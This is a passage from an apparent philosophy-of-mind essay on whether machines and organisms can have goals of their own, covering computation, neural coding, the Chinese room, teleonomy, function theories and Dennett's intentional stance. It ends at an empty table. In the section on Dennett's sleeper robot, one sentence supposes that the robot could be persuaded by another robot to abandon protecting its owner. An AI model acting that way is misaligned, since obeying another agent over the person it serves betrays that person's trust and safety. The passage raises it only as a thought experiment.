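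A device that adds two binary digits, A and B, needs two outputs, a carry on the left and a sum on the right. Each digit is 0 or 1, so the total can be as large as two, which is written 10 in binary.

| A | B | Carry | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | zero |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | one |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | one |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | two |

Two of McCulloch and Pitts's units are enough. The carry unit fires only if A and B both fire. The sum unit fires if at least one of them does, unless the carry unit vetoes it. (A and B have to reach the sum unit one step late, so that they arrive together with the veto.)

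A silicon chip gets the same answers in another way. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, describe how a chip's adder consists of smaller adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. One common gate, NAND, gives 0 if both its inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. Five of them can add A and B:

1. N = A NAND B
2. P = A NAND N
3. Q = B NAND N
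4. Sum = P NAND Q
5. Carry = N NAND N

If A and B are both 1, then N is 0, P and Q are both 1, the sum is 0 and the carry is 1, as in the last row of the table. A child who has memorized the four rows would give the same answers without using gates or vetoes.

The vision scientist David Marr, whose scheme Jonas and Kording summarise, separated three questions about such a system. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves, which here is addition. The algorithmic level concerns the steps it uses, which differ between the cells and the chip. The physical level concerns what carries out those steps. An engineer could build the five-gate design from electrical relays or water valves, and only the answer to the physical question would change.

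The American philosopher Hilary Putnam applied this idea to mental states in the 1960s. According to functionalism, the view he founded, a state is pain because of the role it plays. Injury tends to cause it, and it tends to cause distress and attempts to get away, depending on what else the creature believes and wants. An octopus has a very different brain from ours, but it is in pain if it is in a state that plays that role. Wanting something would likewise depend only on organisation, so a machine with the right organisation would want things in the same sense as an animal does.

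The computer was a much stronger analogy for the mind than the clock. A clock's wheels push one another, but nothing in the clock depends on what they mean. In a computer's adder, a voltage both stands for a number and drives the next gate, so a purely physical process produces the correct sum. The adder is a small example of how a thought might have effects because of what it is about, without a soul directing it.

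The weak point of functionalism is the step from adding to wanting. Anything that reliably gives the right sums has added, whatever it is made of, but a computer simulation of a storm produces no rain. Functionalists have to show that pain and desire are like addition in this respect, not like rain. The philosopher John Searle argued that even understanding is unlike addition, because a system can follow rules for symbols without knowing what they mean.

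### Watt's governor and the case against computation

The Australian philosopher Tim van Gelder attacked computationalism from another side in 1995. He asked how an engineer might keep a steam engine at a constant speed while its load and steam pressure vary. An engineer who thinks in terms of computation might design a governor that repeats these steps:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
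3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure and calculate how far to turn the throttle valve.
4. Turn the valve, and start again.

Watt's governor has no such steps. Two balls hang on hinged arms from an upright spindle that the flywheel turns. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the valve, which opens again as the engine slows and the arms sink.

At a steady speed, the arms rest where the tendency of the balls to fly outwards balances their weight. If the arms hang from the centre of the spindle and weigh little themselves, the balance is at

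cos θ = g / (l × Ω²)

where θ is the angle between arm and spindle, l is the arm's length, Ω is the rate of turning in radians per second, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For arms 40 centimetres long, the angle is about 27 degrees at 50 turns a minute, 52 degrees at 60 and 63 degrees at 70.

But the angle also affects the speed, through the valve, so each continuously changes the other. Van Gelder thought cognition might be like this. A brain, a body and their surroundings would influence one another continuously, and differential equations would describe them better than a program would. Van Gelder (1998), *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, sums this up in the slogan "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" and defends it as an open empirical hypothesis.

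Van Gelder also denied that Watt's governor represents anything. The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, since the angle varies with the speed and the valve uses it to correct the speed. Bechtel's argument is a good one because the arms can misrepresent the speed and so make the governor do the wrong thing. If someone props them up by hand, the valve closes even when the engine is already too slow. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) is by a longtime admirer of van Gelder's argument who was partly persuaded by Bechtel's reply.

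Van Gelder argued in defence that the arms lag behind when the engine changes speed, so their angle matches the speed only once both have settled. That is true, but a bathroom scale also takes a second to settle and still indicates weight.

Bechtel's reply does not answer the other half of van Gelder's case, because a device can represent a speed without calculating with it step by step. Whether the governor computes depends on whether computation has to proceed in steps. Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, argues that critics of computationalism have relied too much on intuitions about simple devices like the governor. He suggests that they instead consider the MONIAC, a 1949 machine that modelled a national economy with coloured water flowing between tanks. The water moved continuously and the flows affected one another, as van Gelder wanted, yet economists built the machine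 to work out answers. Continuous coupling is therefore compatible with analogue computation.

The governor is also a poor model of much of what minds do. It responds to a flywheel that is always there, but a person planning next month's journey has to take account of trains that have not yet left and cannot physically affect the planning. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made this objection in 1994, and it suggests that van Gelder's model fits catching a ball better than planning a trip.

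### What the neural code is for

Neuroscientists often say that a cell "encodes" the angle of a line or the direction of a sound, meaning that the cell's firing varies with that angle or direction. *The origin of the coding metaphor in neuroscience* (Garson, 2019) attributes this way of speaking largely to the British physiologist Edgar Adrian, who found early in the twentieth century that nerves fire faster when a stimulus is stronger.

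The French neuroscientist Romain Brette wants his colleagues to drop the coding metaphor. His article *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) drew 27 commentaries, which he answered together in *Neural coding* (2019). He argues that describing neural firing as a code confuses the experimenter's position with the animal's. An experimenter who chooses the stimulus and records the firing can learn which goes with which, and can then work out the stimulus from the firing alone. The animal has only the firing and never sees these correspondences.

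One example in the exchange is the heart. Its cells fire faster when an animal runs faster, so a researcher could estimate running speed from their firing rate, but hardly anyone would say that the heart encodes running speed. Two commentators replied that this was not a "reasonable coding analysis". Brette answered that they had not explained what makes an analysis reasonable, which was the point in dispute.

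Other commentators agreed that researchers should ask what the brain can decode, not what researchers can. Brette objects to this too, because decoding a signal means turning it back into the original message, and the brain doesn't turn its firing back into angles and wavelengths. If part of the brain did read the code, researchers would still have to explain how that part understands it.

Brette is right that a correlation isn't enough, but his objection to decoding relies on too strict a standard. The valve on Watt's engine uses the angle of the arms without translating it back into a speed or understanding anything. One can say that a signal carries information for a system if later parts of the system respond to it in a way that suits what it indicates, and if changing the signal changes the behaviour accordingly. Barn owls provide evidence of this kind. Some of their cells fire most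 when a sound reaches one ear a particular fraction of a millisecond before the other, and electrically stimulating cells in the owl's map of space makes the bird turn its head in the matching direction.

The same standard helps in judging a claim about animals that steer by the sun. The psychologist Randy Gallistel, another commentator, argued that their brains must subtract the sun's current bearing from the course they want, and so must encode both angles. Brette replies that a human navigator would solve the problem this way, but the animal need not. He is right on this limited point, because different steps can produce the same function, as with the adder, so knowing the function is never enough to identify the steps.

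Brette traces the mistake to Marr's levels, which he says researchers treat as independent because they are independent in computers. Engineers design hardware so that its physics will not interfere with the program, but nobody designed the brain that way. In a living cell, the same chemistry may carry a signal, feed the cell and rebuild a connection. This is a good reason not to settle on an algorithm before looking for the cells that carry it out, but researchers can keep asking Marr's three questions, since the answers to one can constrain the answers to another.

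Garson thinks the debate should be about whether the metaphor is still useful, not whether it is true. The metaphor helped Adrian ask how patterns of firing relate to patterns of stimulation. Brette objects that meteorologists relate air pressure to rain without supposing that one encodes the other. He accepts that talk of coding suits the optic nerve, a bottleneck through which the eye must send what it registers. But even there, he points out, animals living in the same surroundings can have quite different colour vision, so the statistics of the scene do not determine what the eye should send.

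The AI researchers Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019) also had reservations. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, they call the coding metaphor an insufficient guide for building a system that learns to reach goals in a changing environment. Brette quotes them as reporting that the richest insights in their field came from studying "control, optimization, and learning processes".

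### Simulating, computing and being a laptop

In 2022, Timothy Lillicrap, who worked on that commentary, and the neuroscientist Blake Richards argued that the dispute over whether the brain is a computer is largely about what "computer" means. Most people use the word for something like a laptop, which works through a stored list of instructions mostly in sequence, and the brain plainly doesn't work that way. Computer scientists use it for any physical system that could in principle compute whatever is computable. Lillicrap and Richards said the brain is literally a computer in that sense, since a person with enough time, pencils and paper can carry out any program.

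Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, answers that "in principle" leaves out the important part. An infinite pile of electronic components could also compute anything if someone assembled it in the right way, but nobody calls the pile a computer. He argues that something is a computer because one can program it. A cat cannot follow written instructions, as a person can, or program itself to play chess. If an observer rewired the cat's brain until it played, the observer would be the programmer. The brain surgeon Wilder Penfield believed that the brain is literally a computer, and he could say that the mind programs it because he thought the mind was separate from the brain. Brette says that those who reject a separate mind can describe the programming only in metaphors, such as "programmed by evolution".

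Brette is right about cats, because the pencil-and-paper case shows only that educated people can act as universal computers, not that brains in general are universal computers. But programmability matters less than he suggests, since a system can compute without being programmable. The five-gate adder can do nothing but add, yet it certainly computes. A cat's brain could likewise compute a great deal without being a computer in his sense.

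A brain can be *simulated* if a program can predict what it will do. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, which a computer can solve in small steps. The membrane does not go through those steps, just as planets do not go through the steps an astronomer uses to calculate their orbits. Nobody has simulated a whole human brain in such detail, but even a perfect simulation would not show that the brain runs a program.

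The claim that the brain *computes* is stronger. It requires that the brain have states that represent something, and that these states change according to a rule about what they represent, as the adder's voltages follow the rules of arithmetic. Researchers have to establish this case by case, and the barn owl is one of the better-supported cases. The claim that all cognition is computation goes far beyond such evidence.

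The brain differs from a laptop in nearly every respect. Its cells work in parallel, it has no separate store for its instructions, and it changes its own connections as it works. But the claim that brains compute doesn't require them to resemble laptops, so objections to the laptop comparison, including many of Brette's, don't count against it. Successful simulations of the brain don't count as evidence for it either.

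### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

If brains do compute, neuroscientists need methods that can discover how. Jonas and Kording tested the usual methods on a system that engineers already understand, the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its wiring and written a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each.

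"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first copies studies of brain damage. It disables the transistors of a simulated chip one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checks whether each of three video games still draws its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. Each transistor belongs to some simple circuit, such as an adder, that a particular game happens to need at that moment. It would therefore be a mistake to call those that stop only *Donkey Kong* "*Donkey Kong* transistors", as the logic of many lesion studies would suggest.

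The other methods did little better:

- Some transistors switched more often when the last dot on the screen had a particular brightness, as cells in the visual system do. None of the five examples that Jonas and Kording show was directly involved in setting the brightness.
- Averaged over small regions, the chip's activity had rhythms much like those of a brain. The rhythms were by-products of the computation and revealed little about it.
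- A statistical test of which regions influence which correctly found that the registers, where the chip holds numbers, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. In *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction.
- A method that reduces the activity of all the transistors to six patterns found the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing. This was correct, but it didn't explain how the chip processes anything.

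Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and an exact record of every transistor, and no neuroscientist has comparable data for a human brain. They conclude that more data alone will not produce understanding.

The test was harsher in some respects than real neuroscience. Nobody was playing the games, so the chip was only starting them up. Jonas and Kording say that damaging transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers who suspected that the chip contained an adder could also have looked for one. Some of these methods may suit brains better, since damage to different areas often causes different and predictable losses. The study undermines the inference, which Brette also criticizes, that if activity varies with a stimulus, the stimulus shows what the activity is for. It doesn't bear on whether the brain computes,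 because the methods failed on a chip that certainly does.

### Networks that predict brains and behaviour

Artificial neural networks descend from McCulloch and Pitts's units, with connections that training adjusts. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects could also predict the firing of cells in a monkey's visual cortex. Researchers show the same pictures to the network and the animal, find the weighted mixture of the units' activity that best matches each cell's firing, and test the match on new pictures. They have since done the same with language models and brain recordings from people reading.

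A language model may predict brain scans well for simple reasons. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined some of the language results in 2024 and 2025. Brain scans change slowly, so two scans taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. Earlier researchers had chosen their test sentences at random, so most of them were next to sentences used for fitting. In that set-up, a measure based only on closeness in time predicted the scans better than the language models did. When the team held out whole passages instead, sentence length, sentence position and fixed word meanings accounted for most of what a trained model could predict.

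In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model they had trained further on more than ten million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' own models did in almost every experiment, and still predicted choices well after some changes to the tasks. The extra training also made its internal activity a better predictor of brain scans.

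Critics deny that this makes Centaur a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to choose one particular option every time, Centaur often still gave the original participants' answers, whereas a person would have followed the order. This suggests that Centaur partly relies on regularities in the data that have nothing to do with understanding the task.

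A model that predicts well is still useful because it shows how much regularity a theory has to explain, and researchers can examine and alter it far more freely than a person. But to explain how people choose, a network would have to reach its answers by steps that people also take, and fail where people fail. The tests with digits and altered instructions check for this, but an accuracy score does not. Centaur can also predict that a participant will pick the slot machine that pays more, even though Centaur has no stake in the winnings.

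## Where a system's purposes come from: users, selection or interpretation

Centaur's predictions are about gamblers and slot machines. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. Beliefs and desires have it too, since a belief that it is raining is about the weather and a wish for tea is about tea. A goal is always directed at something, so explaining how a system's states come to be about things should help explain how it comes to have goals.

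The American philosopher John Haugeland distinguished derived intentionality from original intentionality. A printed sentence about the Nile has derived intentionality, because it is about the Nile only through the people who write and read it that way. A reader's thought seems to be about the Nile without anyone else interpreting it, which would make its intentionality original. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, philosophers and biologists disagreed about whether a machine's purposes could be original in this sense. Some held that a machine's purposes belong to the people who use it. Others traced purposes to a history of selection, and Daniel Dennett argued that a system's purposes depend on how well we can predict its behavior by ascribing purposes to it.

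### Searle's Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story never mentions this. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle denied that this program or any better one would understand a story just by running.

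Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside treat one batch as a story, another as questions, and the characters he returns as answers. The rules are so good that his answers match a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories. From outside, the two sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English ones. He has done everything a computer following these rules would do, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

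The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies Putnam's functionalism as the target of Searle's argument. Searle did not object to what he called weak AI, which uses computers only as tools for studying the mind. On that view, a computer's apparent understanding is "just as-if", in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*.

The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thought this absurd. He argued that people say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature because tools are extensions of human purposes, so we naturally describe them in the terms we use for ourselves. He later distinguished three cases. A thirsty person has intrinsic intentionality. The French sentence for "I am thirsty" has derived intentionality, because French speakers give it that meaning.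 A dry lawn that a gardener calls thirsty has no intentionality, and Searle called this case "as-if" intentionality.

Researchers at Berkeley gave what Searle calls the systems reply. They argue that the man in the room is one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle adds that if suitable inputs and outputs were enough for a subsystem to understand something, a stomach might understand things too.

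Searle cannot infer that the system doesn't understand from the fact that the man doesn't. Suppose the rules encode a chess program and the characters stand for moves. Someone who had never heard of chess could memorise the rules and beat a strong player. His moves would set traps and protect the king, though he wouldn't know he was playing chess. A process in someone's head can therefore have properties that the person lacks. But getting the right results may be enough for playing chess, as it is for addition, and not enough for understanding. The example therefore gives no positive reason to think that the system understands.

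Others proposed the robot reply, which puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causal connections with the world. Searle points out that proponents of this reply concede that symbols alone are not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of the characters he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and learns no Chinese from it. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states.

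That conclusion goes well beyond the example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a fancy robot might have desires and beliefs at the level of a dog's without understanding any language. Dogs want things without understanding Chinese, so the man's failure to learn Chinese has little bearing on whether the robot wants anything.

Searle thought that a machine made by people could have a mind. He held that brains are machines, and that an artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like ours would think. He allowed that some other chemistry might also work, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. On his view, an artefact with goals of its own would need whatever causal powers enable brains to produce intentionality.

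Searle did not say which powers of the brain produce a mind, so nobody can test an artefact for them. He ascribed minds to dogs because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because they are made of similar stuff to us. A silicon robot could meet the first condition but not the second. Its material would count against it only if we knew which properties of brains matter, and Searle left that to future research.

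### Haugeland on caring

Haugeland had a different complaint, that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, lecture notes on his 1979 essay about language, quotes the phrase. In one of his examples, a friend kept a white rat that followed her around campus. When a dog frightened it, the rat ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled the rat out, and passers-by applauded.

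A translator putting "sheepishly" into German has to choose among words meaning simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought that only someone who appreciated the embarrassment could choose correctly, and that appreciating it requires a sense of oneself as something that can be awkwardly compromised. Computers had no such sense, so he expected them to fail at ordinary language as well as literature.

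*Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) objects that Haugeland had not shown that a system must simulate the processes behind such feelings to understand them. It adds that even if the system must simulate them, it could do so without having the feelings. Language models have since strengthened the objection, because they can translate stories like this one and explain why the woman was embarrassed, yet few people think the models feel embarrassment.

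Haugeland distinguished the claim that a machine would be a hollow shell however well it behaved from the claim that it would never behave well enough. He thought the second claim more likely to succeed. He admitted that a robot that seemed sympathetic, embarrassed and offended on the right occasions would be hard to dismiss as unfeeling metal.

*Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) applies Haugeland's essay to language models. Lemelin argues that a system cannot understand anything unless it cares and can take responsibility. If that is right, a good translation does not prove that a system understands. But then the argument can't rely on the evidence Haugeland hoped to get from bad translations, and it needs another reason to think that understanding requires caring.

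By Haugeland's standard, an artefact with goals of its own would have to care whether it reached them. Requiring guilt and embarrassment of every system with its own goals is too strict, since a bacterium has neither. A simpler kind of stake might be enough, and some philosophers look for one in an organism's need to stay alive.

### Teleonomy and the genetic programme

Neither Searle nor Haugeland explains how anything could have purposes before there were people to confer them. This question had long embarrassed biologists. Colin Pittendrigh observed in 1958 that other biologists would say a turtle came ashore *and* laid its eggs because they were afraid to say it came ashore *to* lay them. They thought "to" implied that the future eggs caused the turtle to come ashore. Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomic" so that biologists could describe a system as directed towards an end without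 implying this.

Ernst Mayr wanted to restrict the word "teleonomic" to systems that operate on a programme of coded information. His example was the wood thrush, which migrates in autumn "in order to escape" the northern winter. Replacing the phrase with "and thereby escapes" would leave out why the bird migrates. Mayr's explanation is that the bird has inherited a programme that controls the migration, and that selection shaped the programme because birds that left in time had more surviving young.

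Mayr and, separately, the French biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod introduced the idea of a genetic programme in 1961. Jacob and Monod had studied how *E. coli* switches on production of the enzymes that digest lactose, the sugar in milk. When there is no lactose, a protein called a repressor binds to the DNA and blocks the genes for these enzymes. When lactose arrives, the cell turns a little of it into a related molecule, which binds to the repressor and makes it release the DNA. The cell can then use the genes to make the enzymes. Once the lactose has gone, the repressor binds to the DNA again. The bacterium therefore makes the enzymes when they are useful, without having to foresee when it will need them.

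Monod went further in 1970 and made teleonomy part of the definition of life. But having a programme cannot distinguish organisms from machines, because Mayr deliberately defined "programme" broadly enough to cover a clock that strikes the hour, and even the weight inside a loaded die. Taylor had used a weighted roulette wheel to ridicule the cybernetic definition of purpose, and Mayr accepted nearly the same example. If the turtle has a purpose that the die lacks, the difference must lie in where the programme came from.

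### What a heart is for

The American philosopher Larry Wright made origins part of the definition of function in 1973. On his analysis, the function of X is Z if

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Both are consequences of the heart's being there, so condition 2 does not distinguish them. Condition 1 does, since animals have hearts today because earlier hearts helped their owners by pumping blood. The noise is useful to doctors, but it doesn't explain why animals have hearts.

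Pumping and thumping happen together on every beat, but we can tell which one selection favored by imagining them separated. If some ancestral animals had had strong, quiet hearts and others weak, noisy ones, the strong, quiet hearts would have spread. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There was selection of noisy hearts, because hearts that pump happen to make a noise, but there was selection only for pumping.

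Wright's analysis also explains how a part can have a function it fails to perform. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, because pumping is why animals have hearts. The feedback equation for a thermostat doesn't account for this kind of failure, since it describes only what the system does, not what it is supposed to do.

Christopher Boorse found a counterexample to Wright's analysis in 1976. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak and releases chlorine, which knocks out the scientist before he can fix it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas is released as a result of the leak, so on Wright's analysis releasing gas is the leak's function.

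Ruth Millikan's theory, published in 1984, avoids this result by requiring a history of copying. An item's selected function is something its ancestors did that helps explain why they multiplied. The leak has no ancestors, so it has no selected function. Millikan also allows for new functions. A chameleon on a surface where no chameleon has sat before may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had. The pattern has the function of matching that surface, because selection favoured the mechanism that produces such patterns. In the same way, a person can want to walk on the Moon although no ancestor did, because the capacity to form new desires has a history of selection.

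### How a state can be wrong

If a state can be about something, it should also be able to get that thing wrong. Smoke indicates fire, but smoke without fire is not a mistake. The American philosopher Fred Dretske looked for the point at which mistakes become possible, and his best-known example is a bacterium to which oxygen is toxic. In the northern hemisphere the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards towards the north. The bacterium contains tiny magnets that line it up with the field, so it swims down, away from the oxygen near the surface. Someone holding a bar magnet above the water can make it swim up and die.

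When a bar magnet leads a bacterium away from safe water, the bacterium's own magnets may be misrepresenting where that water is, or they may represent only the direction of the local magnetic field, and do so correctly. Dretske thought that the case did not settle which description was correct. Millikan argues that we should look at the parts of the bacterium that use the signal. Lining up with the field helped the bacterium's ancestors only when it took them to water with little oxygen, so on her account the signal represents that water and the bar magnet causes an error. Her answer is better because it ties what the signal represents to why it was useful.

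Dretske wanted a stronger connection between what a state represents and what it does. A jay that eats a monarch butterfly vomits, and afterwards refuses butterflies with the same wing pattern. Some state in its brain already responded to the pattern, and learning connected that state to the bird's behaviour *because* the state indicated the pattern. What the state is about therefore helps explain what this particular bird does. Dretske told Dennett that an artefact might acquire original intentionality by learning this way, but that nobody could build one that had it from the start.

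Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, objected that Dretske needs a moment when learning stops and the meaning becomes fixed, because a response during training could equally be a mistake or part of what is being learned. Dennett added that if learning can give a state its meaning, natural selection should be able to do the same for unlearned states over many generations.

Dennett's example is the newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest. Selection favoured this behaviour because it gives the chick more of its foster parents' food, but the chick doesn't know this. The behaviour has a function, but it is less clear whether the chick has the *goal* of removing rivals, since a heart also has a function and doesn't want anything. For Millikan, a desire is a special case of something with a function. It is an inner state that represents an outcome and has the function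 of helping to bring it about.

On this theory, an artefact could easily have a function, since its makers' purposes would give it one. It would have goals that came from its own history only if its control states descended from earlier ones that were copied or kept because of their effects. Whether training a neural network provides such a history is disputed.

### A duplicate without ancestors

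In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp, destroying him and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica walks home, greets his friends and appears to carry on with his work, but it has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing. If functions and goals depend on history, its heart does not have the function of pumping blood, and it does not want to drink when it reaches for a glass of water.

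Millikan accepts this consequence. She offers a theory of what functions actually are, as chemists have a theory of what water is. An imaginary liquid that only resembled water would not be an objection to the chemists' theory. This defence is reasonable for hearts, because every heart that biologists study has ancestors. It is less convincing for goals. The replica would look for water, try another door if the kitchen was locked, and die if it never found any, all because of how it is organised now. A theory that denies it a goal seems to explain how goals came to exist rather than what it is to have one.

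The philosopher Denis Walsh objects that the selection account has the order of explanation backwards. Darwin's argument begins with a struggle for existence, in which organisms feed, defend themselves, repair injuries and adjust to their surroundings. Natural selection occurs across a population when some organisms do this better than others. In Walsh's view, selection cannot be what makes organisms purposive, because there would be no selection unless they were already striving to live.

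Walsh's claim is too strong if it covers all selection, which needs only variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. The self-copying programs that arose from random bytes spread and displaced other programs, though they neither repaired themselves nor avoided anything. But Walsh is right about ordinary organisms. A history of selection can explain why bacteria that swim towards sugar are common, yet each bacterium was already using the sugar to stay alive, whatever its ancestors had done.

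### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett agrees that selection gives organs their functions, but he denies that there is always a further fact about what a state really means or a system really wants. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will do what serves those wants.

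The intentional stance works well for a chess program. A typical position allows 30 to 35 legal moves, and nobody could predict the program's choice by following the current through its circuits. But someone who assumes that the program wants to win and can see the threats on the board may narrow the choice to two or three moves within seconds.

For Dennett, the success of such predictions is all there is to having beliefs and goals. He defends this with the example of an American vending machine that accepts quarters. A genuine quarter and a good fake put the machine into the same internal state. We say the machine is right about the quarter and wrong about the fake only because its owners installed it to detect quarters.

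Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as American quarters. The balboa puts the machine into Q, which now counts as correct, while an American quarter counts as a fake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about what Q means than how the machine came to be there. If the local drinks company chose it for its ability to detect balboas, its response to the very first one is correct. If it arrived by mistake, that response means nothing.

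Most philosophers would accept this about a vending machine, but Dennett applies it to animals and people as well. Many animals, from fish to humans, have nerve cells that respond to patterns with left-right symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before there were buildings, almost the only thing that looked symmetrical in this way was another animal facing you. The cells might signal symmetry, or a predator, or that somebody is looking. Dennett holds that once we know what the cells respond to and how this helped the animals, no further fact makes one of these the true meaning. He says the same about human thoughts, including our own thoughts about what we mean.

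Dennett sides here with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that there may be no fact about which of several translations of a foreign language is correct. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* objects that Quine's thesis has almost nothing to do with Dennett's serious interests, and that Dennett makes unnecessary opponents by taking on everyone who disagrees with Quine. Dennett's own claim that thoughts are indeterminate also seems optional to his view, since one can hold that goals are whatever the intentional stance reveals and still think that it usually reveals the same goals to everyone.

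### The robot and its sleeping owner

In his main argument about artefacts, Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. She can hibernate in a capsule until 2401, but the capsule needs energy and protection for about four hundred years, and she can't rely on her descendants to look after it. A fixed installation couldn't move out of the way if somebody decided to build a motorway through it. So she puts the capsule inside a large robot that can move, find fuel and avoid danger.

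She will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other sleepers may have had the same idea, and their robots will compete with hers for energy, so it must also be able to judge when to cooperate. It will form subsidiary goals, some of which may take a century. Some may be mistakes, and another robot might even persuade it to give up protecting her. Dennett's opponents would say that the robot only behaves as if it had goals, because all its purposes come from its owner. He replies as follows:

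1. The robot exists to preserve its owner, and its purposes derive from that task.
2. Natural selection produced human beings as, in Richard Dawkins's phrase, "survival machines" for their genes.
3. Human purposes therefore derive from something else in the same way.
4. Anyone who denies that the robot has real purposes because they are derived must deny that people have them.

Unlike the owner, genes and natural selection want nothing, so they have no purposes from which human ones could be derived. Dennett welcomes this, because if every purpose had to come from an earlier mind, no purpose could ever have begun. The series must therefore start with a process that represents nothing. Dennett's *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* compares Darwin's discovery that a process can produce excellent designs without understanding them to Turing's discovery that a machine can calculate without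 knowing what arithmetic is.

The argument succeeds against the view that a designed thing cannot have goals of its own because something else designed it. It does not answer Searle, who allowed that an artefact could think and whose objection concerned programs, not designers. Nor does it establish that the robot has goals of its own. The robot and its owner could both get their purposes from elsewhere and still differ in ways that matter. The owner will suffer if her plans fail, but the story leaves open whether the robot can suffer.

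### Does an observer make the goal?

The most common objection to Dennett is that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance. If having a goal depended on someone adopting it, bacteria would have had no goals before there were biologists, and a lectern would acquire one as soon as somebody interpreted it as wanting to stay where it was.

Dennett argues in "Real Patterns" (1991) that an observer chooses whether to look for a pattern but not whether it is there. He counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete list. For a row of 1,000 dots that alternate between black and white, a complete list takes 1,000 binary digits, while the rule "alternate, starting with black" takes very few. If ten dots are the wrong colour, each can be located with ten binary digits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The rule and its ten exceptions therefore take a little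 over 100 digits, still far fewer than the list. With 100 wrong dots, the exceptions alone would take 1,000 digits, as many as the list itself.

The row has this regularity whether or not anyone notices it. Likewise, "it is trying to win" summarises many of a chess program's moves, with exceptions for blunders. The lectern does not qualify as having goals, because ascribing a desire to it predicts nothing beyond what we already expect of heavy furniture. The marble in a bowl does not qualify either, since gravity and the shape of the bowl predict its path just as easily. A thermostat is near the borderline, and Dennett accepts that having goals is a matter of degree.

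Dennett argues that a being who could predict everything from physics, without attributing goals to anyone, would still miss something real. He imagines such a being, a Martian, competing with a human to predict what will happen after a telephone call. In the call, a man tells his wife that he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle of wine in it. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating the movements of billions of particles, and can't understand how the human did it with so little calculation. But the Martian would not know, for instance, that the car would still have come by another road if the usual one had been closed.

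This answers the charge that observers invent goals better than it shows that the goals belong to the system. A torpedo's movements fit the pattern "it is trying to hit the ship" very closely, and the fit is objective. But Jonas's question about whose purpose this is remains open, because predicting what a torpedo will do doesn't show whether hitting the ship matters to it. Dennett would say that for a sufficiently complicated system there is nothing more to ask, but his critics think that is what he needs to prove.

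### What each account requires of the robot

| Account | What makes a goal the system's own | Does the sleeper's robot have such goals? |
|---|---|---|
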